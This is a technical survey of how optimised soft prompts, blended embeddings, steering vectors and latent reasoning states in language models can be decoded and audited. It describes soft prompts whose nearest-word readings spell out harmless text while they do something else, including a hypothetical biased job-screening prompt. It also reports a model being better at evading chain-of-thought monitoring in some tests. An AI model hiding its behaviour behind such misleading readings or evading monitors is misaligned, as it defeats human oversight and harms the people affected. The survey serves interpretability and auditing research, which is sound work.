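# Decoding and auditing optimised and blended vectors in language models

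## What constructed vectors are and how they are made

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Between input and output, it works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long. In ordinary use, each vector comes from text written by a person or the model. But the model accepts any list of the right length, and researchers also make vectors that correspond to no word. They make some by optimisation, which searches for numbers that get the model to do a task. Others are weighted averages of the vectors that stand for words. This report calls both kinds *constructed vectors*.

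A constructed vector can control a model at least as well as a written instruction, but a person can't read a column of 4,096 decimals and judge what it asks for, as they could with a written prompt. Decoding a vector means describing in words what it makes the model do. Auditing it means testing whether that description is right, and whether the vector also does something the description leaves out.

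### From a token to a prediction

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. The full set of tokens is the vocabulary, V. For every token k, the model stores a vector of d numbers, the token's embedding eₖ. These embeddings are the rows of the embedding matrix E, which has d columns. The model takes in a token by looking up its row in E.

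The rows then go through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, each layer computes a new vector of d numbers from the vector below it and from those at earlier positions. This is the hidden state, or activation, for that position and layer. The row for "bank" is the same in every sentence, but a few layers up, the hidden state at that position can differ according to whether the text before it was about rivers or loans. After the last layer a second matrix, the unembedding matrix U, turns the final hidden state h into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

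P(next token) = softmax(U h)

The notation follows *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026). The system picks a token from this distribution, looks up its row in E, and repeats the cycle. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the same process as turning a sequence of tokens into a trajectory through a continuous space, which the model then projects back onto words.

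The model handles tokens at only two points in this cycle, when it looks up a token's vector at the start and when it chooses a token at the end. The steps in between are arithmetic on real numbers, and none of them checks whether an incoming vector is a row of E. The rows of E are a finite set of points in a d-dimensional space, and constructed vectors are other points in that space.

An ordinary hidden state comes from running the model on some text. It may be hard to work out what the state encodes, but one can always point to that text.

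### Optimised vectors

The standard recipe for an optimised vector is prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced as a cheap alternative to retraining a whole model. Take a model M with frozen weights, and a set of examples, each an input x with a desired output y. Place a few vectors p in front of the embeddings of x, and look for the p that makes the desired outputs most probable:

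p* = argmin over p of the sum, over all examples, of loss(M(p, x), y)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The search starts from some initial p. Each step computes how the loss would change if each number in p moved slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The final p is called a *soft prompt*. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 steps per task.

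The largest model tested, Google's T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights. A soft prompt of five vectors for it has 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per vector. With 100 vectors, the default in the experiments, the frozen model matched a fully retrained one on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. Even a single vector gave strong results at that size. A much smaller T5 with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger but had only a text prompt with worked examples.

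This objective neither rewards a vector for being near the embedding of a word such as "summarise" nor penalises it for being far from every embedding. Words can still influence the vector through its starting point. Lester and colleagues compared starting from random values with starting from the embeddings of common tokens or of the task's answer labels. The choice made a large difference to performance in smaller models, but the difference disappeared at 11 billion weights, so at that scale a good soft prompt need not start near a word's embedding.

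The same recipe has other uses if one changes the loss or where the vector is inserted. In text compression, one optimises one or a few vectors until the frozen model reproduces a given passage from them. To change the model's behaviour, one adds a steering vector further up, to the hidden states at some layer. Many steering vectors are the average hidden state on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not, but one can also optimise them directly, in which case they are not derived from prompts.

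Optimisation can also add a new word to a model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, extended the vocabulary by one token and trained only that token's embedding, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The token has a spelling and a grammatical role, but its meaning lies entirely in the d optimised numbers of its embedding. In one experiment it replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". Google's Gemma model never met the length limits when the request used the English word, and met them far more often with the new one. A soft prompt precedes every input, whereas a user can put this token wherever it fits in a sentence, or leave it out and use the original model unchanged.

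Test-time search is a borderline case because it optimises vectors but still produces text at every step. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) optimises vectors afresh for each maths problem. The model writes out a solution, and the method keeps the final-layer hidden states for the first part of it (20 per cent, for instance) and adjusts them to raise a reward. The model itself grades the resulting answer to produce this reward, so the method needs no answer key. Average accuracy over five models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 73.4 to 83.3 per cent under one of the two prompt formats tested. The output layer turns each optimised vector into a token before any further computation, but the resulting text does not always help a reader, because the method often reached the right answer through intermediate steps that made no sense to a person.

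### Mixed embeddings

A mixed embedding involves no search. It is a weighted average of rows of E, which the model receives in place of a single token:

e = Σ wₖ eₖ, with weights wₖ that are not negative and sum to one

A blend with weights of 0.6 on "cat" and 0.4 on "dog" is a point on the straight line between the two embeddings, somewhat nearer to "cat". Blends are mainly used as reasoning tokens. Current models do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Normally the model picks one token at each step and discards the rest of its probability distribution. Soft Thinking, a method that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse, instead uses the model's probabilities as the weights wₖ and feeds the blend back into the model. It requires no training.

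A blend is geometrically much more constrained than an optimised vector. It always stays within the region enclosed by the token embeddings, whereas gradient descent can move an optimised vector to any point in the space. Whoever makes a blend also knows which embeddings went into it and in what proportions. Knowing this is not enough to predict how the model will use the blend, in particular whether it will treat it as a mixture at all.

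### Latent thoughts

Some experimental models produce wordless inputs for themselves. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built the best-known example, Coconut. After the question comes a marker token that opens a latent stretch. From there on the model picks no tokens. It takes the final hidden state h at one position and uses it, as it is, as the input embedding for the next. If the marker stands at position i, the inputs run

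e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

until a second marker closes the stretch and ordinary text resumes. Each fed-back state is a *latent thought*. The number of latent thoughts is usually fixed in advance.

A model needs training to use these inputs, and Coconut's training goes in stages. The model first learns from complete written solutions. At stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the loss counts only the remaining text. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains a latent thought to help predict what comes later, rather than to compress the step it replaces. The deleted step is therefore not necessarily a translation of the latent thought.

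*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also feeds the last hidden state back, but first passes it through a small two-layer network and a normalisation step. The training differs more, because one model is both teacher and student. As teacher it works through the written solution, and as student it gets six latent thoughts instead. Besides the usual losses on the teacher's and student's outputs, a third term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at all layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". The latent thoughts have no targets of their own, so they can take any form that brings the student's states at the colon close to the teacher's.

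On GSM8K, a CODI version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 43.7 per cent. GPT-2 scored 44.1 per cent with written reasoning and 19.1 per cent with no reasoning steps. CODI's figure comes from a single run, so its score and the written-reasoning score are best treated as equal. With a Llama model of about a billion weights, the gap was wider, with CODI scoring 55.6 per cent and written reasoning 61.6 per cent.

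Latent thoughts fit neither definition of a constructed vector. Training adjusts the model's weights, which then compute new latent thoughts for each question, so nobody searches for them individually as one does for a soft prompt. They are not averages of word embeddings either. Like ordinary hidden states, they are computed in response to a written question. But an ordinary chain of thought has a token at every position, while the positions between question and answer in a latent reasoning model hold only vectors. For this reason, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, consider such models harder for humans to monitor. Latent thoughts are difficult to read in the same way as constructed vectors, and much of the evidence on reading tools comes from Coconut and CODI.

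### Whether deployed models reason this way

No widely deployed model is publicly known to replace its written reasoning with latent thoughts. The research models that do this are small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) rebuilt both Coconut and CODI, and its largest model has about four billion weights.

The nearest thing to an exception is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the start of September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing one anonymous source, that Astra uses "recurrent depth". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). He also said that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*).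 A week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still described the architecture as a rumour. A later Understanding AI article, *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, treats it as settled that OpenAI made a change that lets its models compute for longer before each reasoning token.

Even if the report is accurate, recurrent depth differs from what Coconut does. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer model that runs its data through the middle two layers three times. The data pass through eight layers in total, much as in an ordinary eight-layer model, and a token still comes out at the end. The loop runs inside the computation for one token, so the written chain of thought remains, though each token in it may have more unwritten computation behind it. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 models still have a chain of thought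 to monitor, according to the company's safety report, which thezvi quotes in the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also concedes in the report that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading that monitoring in some tests.

So the answer depends on what companies choose to disclose. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* is part of a proposal that companies disclose more. It defines a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting any of it into words.

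### Tools for reading vectors

Most tools for reading vectors were designed for hidden states produced by text. The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the computation had ended there, and shows which tokens that state makes most likely. One can apply the output layer to a latent thought in Coconut in the same way, though the model itself never does.

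A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's hidden states. It can show that a hidden state contains this information, but not that the model uses it. *Patching* tests whether the model uses what a hidden state contains, by replacing the state in one run with the corresponding state from another and checking whether the output changes.

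A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called features, and ideally each stands for something a person can name. A *verbal decoder* is a language model that takes a vector as input and describes it in ordinary sentences.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and many verbal decoders normally learn from hidden states produced by text. An optimised vector may be unlike any of these states, which makes it *off-distribution* for the tool. The tool will still return an answer, which may be fluent but wrong. The goal is a *faithful* description, one that matches what the vector makes the model do.

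The most obvious tool, *nearest-word projection*, needs no training. It replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it, so that the result can be read as text, but it mostly fails on soft prompts.

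## Reading a vector by its nearest words

The argument for reading a constructed vector by its nearest words is that a soft prompt occupies the same d-dimensional space as the token embeddings, where tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together. So a vector close to "summary" and "summarise" probably makes the model summarise. This assumes that the model responds to a vector much as it responds to the vector's neighbours.

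Nearest-word projection needs a measure of similarity, sim. The reading of a vector p is then

word(p) = the token k with the highest sim(p, eₖ)

The usual measures of similarity are Euclidean distance (the smaller, the more similar), the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which favours long embeddings. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The three measures can give different nearest words for the same vector.

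### Word-like vectors, senseless sequences

Lester and colleagues listed the five nearest tokens, by cosine similarity, to vectors in their own soft prompts. Single vectors looked surprisingly like words, with neighbours that clustered by meaning. One had the neighbours "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another had "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space had no such clusters.

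Some neighbours were also related to the task. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. Prompts trained on it often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their neighbours, and Lester and colleagues tentatively suggest that the prompt works partly by preparing the model for that subject. Other neighbours were the names of the answer classes. When a vector started as the embedding of one of these labels, that label was often still among its neighbours after training. Labels also appeared, spread over several vectors, when the prompt had started from random numbers or common tokens, so training must have moved those vectors towards the labels.

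However, the nearest words made little sense when read in order. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same nearest words. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) print the nearest words for some 100-vector BoolQ prompts trained on a much smaller T5. They are a jumble of mostly Romanian words and word fragments, in which the token "yes", one of the two possible answers, recurs throughout. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) object to the method partly because it interprets each vector on its own, and they have the model describe the whole prompt instead.

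A trained vector's nearest word is weak evidence of its meaning if the vector also started at that word. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) compares trained soft-prompt vectors in six models with the tokens they started from. In every model, 84 to 100 per cent of the vectors still had their starting token as nearest word. But in five of the six, the median cosine similarity to that token was 0.25 to 0.34, so a typical vector had turned by 70 to 75 degrees. Around nine tenths of its squared length was therefore at right angles to the token, and the nearest word doesn't describe that part. The starting token can still be nearest because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so a cosine of 0.3 may be higher than that of any other word in the vocabulary. One soft prompt in the same paper scored 78 per cent after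 40 training updates, against 2 per cent for its random starting values. If its vectors behaved like the rest, their nearest words hardly changed while the score rose.

### A soft prompt that reads as any text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to find how far the reading and the effect can come apart. They looked for soft prompts that do one task well while their nearest words spell out a text about something else. To find them, they added a second term to the usual loss of prompt tuning:

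total loss = task loss(p) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

Here t is the target text, E(t) is the sequence of its token embeddings, and L is its length in tokens. The added term is the squared Euclidean distance between the prompt and the text's embeddings, averaged over positions, and γ is its weight. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a very large γ turns the prompt into the text itself, which performs badly on the task.

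Khashabi and colleagues used a frozen GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. They chose 62 target texts irrelevant to the tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. Each search started from the target text's own embeddings and ran for 2,000 steps with γ at 0.01. They repeated each search with three random seeds. For comparison, they trained an ordinary soft prompt of the same length from the same starting point.

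They then read each prompt by its nearest words, using the dot product, and scored the overlap with the target text by F1. F1 combines the share of the target's words found in the reading with the share of the reading's words found in the target. A score of 94 or more usually meant that one word differed.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt (%) | Accuracy, prompt tied to an irrelevant text (%) | Overlap with that text (F1, %) |
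|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, positive or negative) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AGNews (topic of a news story) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (subjective or objective sentence) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (type of answer a question wants) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One AGNews prompt read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts, but it sorted news stories with 89.2 per cent accuracy. An SST-5 prompt read as a line of code that keeps a number between a minimum and a maximum, and it did about as well as the average ordinary prompt.

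The few words that differ from the target text can hint at the task. In one SST-5 prompt, the target text ended in "passive sheep" and the reading in "terrible sheep". In another, "terrible" replaced a comma in the line of code. "Terrible" is the label of the lowest grade in SST-5, so the answer classes appear in the reading here much as they did for Lester and colleagues. Someone who noticed the odd word might guess that the prompt had to do with opinions. But the prompts with a perfect overlap lacked this clue and were only slightly less accurate.

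The detailed results allow a rough check, which suggests that the nearby text may have a small effect on accuracy, but not through its meaning as an instruction. In all five tasks, tying the prompt to an instruction for another task lowered accuracy more than tying it to a random sentence (on average by 2.2 against 0.6 per cent of the ordinary prompt's accuracy). If this happened because the wrong instruction pulled the model slightly off course, a correct description of the prompt's own task should lower accuracy least. But when Khashabi and colleagues used correct descriptions they had written themselves, the average reduction was 1.6 per cent, about the same as for the irrelevant texts taken together.

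With target texts of only four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60 per cent on AGNews, probably because such a short prompt has too few numbers to match the text and also perform the task. With 14 or more tokens, the reading matched the target almost perfectly and accuracy hardly fell. Larger models also lost less accuracy. On SST-2 the loss was 1.2 per cent for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights), 0.5 to 0.7 per cent for the two middle sizes, and 0.2 per cent for the largest (1.5 billion). This trend covers only four old models on one task, but it suggests that scale will not make soft prompts easier to read.

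Khashabi and colleagues had to push their prompts towards the misleading texts, which ordinary prompt tuning does not do, so their result does not show how often the nearest words of an ordinary soft prompt mislead. But the possibility alone is a problem for auditing. They imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt disadvantages a minority group, but the company reassures its customers by showing them the prompt's nearest words, which give a harmless description of the task. A customer who tries the prompt on a few applications, none from that group, will not notice the bias.

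### How a vector keeps its word and changes its effect

Khashabi and colleagues explain the result in two steps, the first of them geometric. Nearest-word projection sends infinitely many vectors to the same token. Let D be the distance from a token's embedding to the closest other embedding. Any point less than D/2 away from the token is more than D/2 away from every other one, so it projects back to the token. Each token thus has a whole region of space around it, and a prompt can move freely within that region without any change in its reading. The argument works for every true measure of distance. (The dot product is not one, and with it a short embedding can lose even its own position to a longer embedding that points the same way. The high overlaps in the table suggest that this seldom mattered.)

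The second step in Khashabi and colleagues' argument is that the model responds differently to different points in a region. Otherwise, moving within the region would not change the output. A soft prompt enters below the first layer, so every layer acts on it, and a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. Khashabi and colleagues cite the trend with model size as support, but the larger GPT-2 models have longer embeddings as well as more layers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of having more numbers to adjust.

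A toy example shows both steps. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and the vocabulary contains "good" at (3, 0, 0) and "bad" at (0, 3, 0). The model computes a score from its input (x, y, z) and answers "positive" if the score is above zero:

score = x − y − 0.5z

All the words have z = 0, so testing the model on text can't show that it responds to z. In this example, a soft prompt starts at "good" and training moves it 10 units along z.

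| Vector | Distance to "good" | Distance to "bad" | Cosine with "good" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 4.2 | 1 | 3 |
| "bad" (0, 3, 0) | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| soft prompt (3, 0, 10) | 10 | 10.9 | 0.29 | −2 |

The soft prompt's nearest word is "good" by Euclidean distance, by cosine and by dot product (9 against 0), and would remain so however far the vector moved along z. But the model outputs "negative" almost as strongly as it would for "bad". The cosine of 0.29 is in the range that *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* reports for real soft prompts.

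The vector doesn't have to move far. If the model's weight on z were −5 instead of −0.5, moving one unit would give the same score of −2. The waywardness experiment is closer to this case, because the distance term kept the prompts near their target texts and the search had to find directions in which the model is very sensitive.

### What token geometry says about closeness

The toy example assumes that words leave some directions empty. Real embeddings probably leave none exactly empty, but around a given token most directions are nearly so. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, estimated the number of directions in which one can move from a token and still find other tokens nearby. For ordinary tokens in Mistral-7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the median was about six. They conclude that most of the space is not near any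 token in a meaningful sense.

Soft prompts can end up outside the regions that words occupy. In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) found that the starting point strongly affects where a tuned vector ends up, and that models can work well with vectors from entirely new regions. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) cite evidence that soft prompts lie in regions apart from those of natural language, and consider nearest-word readings often misleading. So soft prompts share a space with words only in that their vectors have the same number of entries.

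A token's nearest neighbours are sometimes related to it in meaning. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists nearest neighbours in a medium-sized GPT-2. Those of "Police" include "cops", "Officers" and "NYPD", those of "Nissan" include "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota", and those of "2018" include other years. But the neighbours of the fragment "oit" include "Ire", "mathemat" and "yip", and those of "ussed" are similarly mixed. For a token such as "Z", the neighbours are similar in spelling but not in meaning. Lee and colleagues also counted how many directions they needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. Tokens that needed fewer directions than a random vector (about 605) tended to have coherent neighbours, while those that needed more tended not to. They judged coherence by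 eye, on a small sample. Still, a vocabulary contains many fragments, and if a soft-prompt vector lands among them, its nearest words would mean little even if the model did treat the vector like its neighbours.

A more formal test is whether the embeddings form a manifold, a surface that may curve but looks flat and smooth from close up. People who rely on distances between embeddings often assume this. On a manifold, the number of tokens within a radius r of a given token should grow as r raised to the power of the manifold's dimension, so a plot on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with the dimension as its slope. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) looked for tokens at which the slope changes abruptly. They found 68 among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 among Pythia-6.9B's 50,254, and 33 in Llemma-7B and 40 in Mistral-7B, which each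 have 32,016. They warn that distance along such an irregular surface may not correspond to any difference in meaning.

This is only about one token in a thousand. One irregular point shows that the whole set is not a smooth surface, but it is weak evidence about the neighbours of "police". However, the remaining tokens may not all be regular, because passing the test is not evidence of regularity. The irregular tokens were mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word, which fits the lists of Lee and colleagues. The results also depend on an upper limit for the radius, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting a sample of the plots.

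Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, corrects part of this picture. In many models, some embeddings are much shorter than the rest, so they lie close to the origin and distort measurements of dimension at small radii. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT-2's embeddings and reran the test of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 tokens, the median dimension fell from 507 to 41. The test still found irregular tokens, two instead of three. In ten of eleven models, a related estimate for the whole vocabulary was between about 10 and 20, although the embeddings have between 768 and 7,168 numbers. The correction strengthens the point that tokens leave most of the space around them empty.

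The short embeddings also matter for the choice of similarity measure. Take a soft-prompt vector p and an ordinary token e, both of length 1. Their squared Euclidean distance is

‖p − e‖² = 2 − 2 cos(p, e)

A short embedding near the origin is at a squared distance of about 1 from p, regardless of p's direction. The ordinary token is closer only if its cosine with p is above 0.5. The typical soft-prompt vectors in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* have a cosine of around 0.3 with their starting tokens. In a model with a cluster of short embeddings, Euclidean distance would assign such a vector to one of them. Some short embeddings are untrained padding entries, so the "nearest word" might not be a word. Quemy found no such cluster in Gemma-4. Cosine similarity avoids the problem, and *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) mentions a method, PGSPT,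 that reads soft prompts this way. But using cosine similarity does not reduce the waywardness, as the toy example shows.

### Training soft prompts to be readable

Ordinary training does nothing to make soft prompts readable, but one might change it so that it does. Patel and colleagues want the nearest words to be faithful to what the vectors do and also *scrutable*, meaning that a person can understand them. They propose measuring faithfulness by the distance from the vectors to their nearest words, the difference in the model's outputs when the words replace the vectors, and the difference in task performance. Distance is not enough on its own, because the prompts in the waywardness experiment lay close to texts unrelated to their effect. The other two measures require running the model on the words. Patel and colleagues report that replacing ordinary soft prompts with their nearest words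 loses the entire gain in performance.

A method called PEZ, short for Hard Prompts Made Easy, produces a final prompt made of real tokens, so reading it by its nearest words is exact. At each step it replaces the vectors with the embeddings of their nearest tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the underlying vectors. On BoolQ with T5-small, the best of five ordinary soft prompts reached 62 per cent accuracy, while the best PEZ prompt reached 38 per cent, the same as no prompt. Patel and colleagues thought the search had failed to converge, and dropped their plan to add a term for readability. The 24-point gap therefore comes from one failed method on a small model, and a better search might narrow it.

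Patel and colleagues had more success with RLPrompt, which never uses soft vectors. It trains a network to write prompts as text and rewards it for accuracy on the task. They added a reward for low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model (here GPT-2 XL). On SST-2, where guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy, the added reward lowered accuracy from 81 to 71 per cent for prompts of five tokens and from 78 to 69 per cent for prompts of fifteen. The prompts were still unreadable. One five-token prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" without the added reward, and one was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" with it. Some of the longer prompts mostly repeated a few words, such as "Site", "Manager" and "State", which lowers perplexity but doesn't help a person understand the prompt. When the task was to rewrite reviews in a different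 style, the added reward lowered the content score by about 10 per cent and made individual words easier to recognise, but the prompts still did not read as phrases.

Patel and colleagues call the trade-off between readability and performance fundamental, but their evidence for this is thin, and the waywardness results complicate the claim. Khashabi and colleagues obtained perfectly fluent readings while losing less than 2 per cent of accuracy in most tasks. The loss was small because the texts did not have to be true. Performance seems to suffer more when a text must both read well and produce the effect when the model receives it in place of the vectors. Patel and colleagues mention earlier work on image-and-text models that pulls soft prompts towards prompts written by hand, with reasonable results. This pull works much like the distance term in the waywardness experiment, so even if a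 prompt ends up close to a good description, the description may explain none of the prompt's effect.

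## Whether a vector has a unique text or a unique meaning

A text can produce a vector, meaning that the model computes exactly that vector when it reads the text, or it can describe what the vector makes the model do. Almost no constructed vector has a text that produces it, but a text may still describe its effect correctly. The same description can fit several vectors, because different vectors can have the same effect.

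### Why most vectors have no text behind them

At the input to the first layer, text produces only rows of the embedding matrix E, and a trained soft-prompt vector or a blend matches none of them except by coincidence. At higher layers, it is less obvious that no text matches, because some quite different text might produce the same hidden state as a soft prompt or steering vector.

A counting argument makes it very unlikely that an arbitrary vector exactly matches the hidden state of some text. The vocabulary is finite, so one can number all token sequences, starting with the shortest. Each sequence gives one hidden state at its last position in a given layer, so texts produce at most a countable set of points in the d-dimensional space. This set has zero volume, because balls of volume c/2 around the first point, c/4 around the second, and so on cover it with a total volume of at most c,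 and c can be as small as one likes. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has zero probability of equalling one of these points.

Steering vectors are not random, but Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that the conclusion also holds for the usual kind, the difference between two average hidden states. One can deliberately choose a steering vector that turns a state from one text into a state from another, but they proved that the match then almost surely ends at the next token. Their theorems do not cover vectors that gradient descent found for some other purpose, though such a vector could produce a state that matches a text's only by accident.

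### Hidden states that do come from text

An ordinary hidden state has a text behind it by definition, and almost surely only one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at the last position. For two prompts s and s′ and model weights θ, they consider the squared distance between the two states:

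g(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

The parts of a transformer are smooth enough that g is a real-analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the prompts, so g is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, which fall outside a set without volume with probability one. A step of gradient descent almost never flattens a region of the space of weights into a set without volume, so the weights still separate the prompts with probability one after any fixed number of steps. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

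Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. Their algorithm SipIt uses this uniqueness to recover text. It tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed hidden state, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average. PEZ, the search for prompts made of real tokens, recovered none of the prompts. SipIt needs the hidden states at all positions. The last one is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering text from that state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the general problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

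The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama-3.1-8B, there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, so some texts must share a last hidden state. The counting argument also fails at that length. It still holds for texts of up to 1,000 tokens, which can account for fewer than one in 2^48,000 of the possible vectors. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, but the pairs of prompts that are hardest to tell apart get closer together as the context gets longer and the rounding coarser.

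The result means that a reading of a hidden state, unlike a reading of a constructed vector, can be checked against a right answer. If a tool fails to recover something about the prompt from a hidden state, the state still contained that information.

### How close a text can come

One might object that requiring an exact match is too strict, and that a text whose hidden state is close to the vector is enough. It then matters how one measures closeness.

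Choosing the text closest to a steered vector can lose the effect of the steering. Nikolaou and colleagues show that SipIt tolerates errors of up to half the distance between the two closest candidates at a position. Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on steered hidden states from three models with about a billion weights or fewer, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. It found no match even for the first token. When they took the closest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as if unsteered. They also put up to 64 example exchanges before the prompt. With 32 or more, the model began to behave as it did under steering, but its hidden states were further from the steered ones than without any examples. They leave open whether some other prompt comes close to the steered states.

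A better measure is the change in the model's output. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives the formula for a small change δ to a hidden state:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the new next-token probabilities are from the old ones. The matrix F describes how strongly movement in each direction changes those probabilities. By this measure, a text can be far from the vector and still be a good match if the difference lies in directions that barely affect the output. Conversely, the soft prompts in *Prompt Waywardness* were close to the embeddings of unrelated texts but differed from them in their effect on the output.

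How closely two prompts match in output also depends on the inputs tested. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, told a Qwen model in its system prompt to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then looked for a system prompt that made these continuations as probable as possible. They extend the uniqueness result from hidden states to output probabilities, so in theory only the original prompt minimises the expected loss, but in practice a search only gets near that minimum. The average loss was 0.410 with the original prompt and 0.523 with none. Their own method, which trains a soft prompt and has the model put it into words, reached 0.437, and 18 of its 20 texts named the animal. Another search produced gibberish that did almost as well on the number sequences, at 0.452. But when asked for its favourite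 animal, the model gave the right one 88 per cent of the time with the readable texts and 9 per cent with the gibberish.

The method named the animal much less often when the preference came from a steering vector rather than a prompt. In about a third of the runs, it tried a text that named the animal but chose another that fitted the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suspect that a prompt is less expressive than a steering vector and can only hold a lossy version of it. If so, the text with the lowest loss may leave out what an auditor most wants to know.

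All these uniqueness results compare texts with other texts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that when arbitrary vectors are allowed as inputs, an input made to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original input.

### The argument that many vectors have the same effect

Two nearly orthogonal vectors can make a frozen model reproduce the same passage. A vector is identifiable if no other vector, except a longer or shorter copy of it, produces the same outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are normally not identifiable.

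1. Steering adds αv to a hidden state h. The layers above are smooth, so for small α the scores of all tokens change by about αJv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per token and d columns, whose entries are the rates at which each score changes with each number in h.
2. J has a null space, meaning that there are vectors n other than zero with Jn = 0.
3. Then J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect. Any multiple of n works too, so infinitely many vectors share the effect of v.

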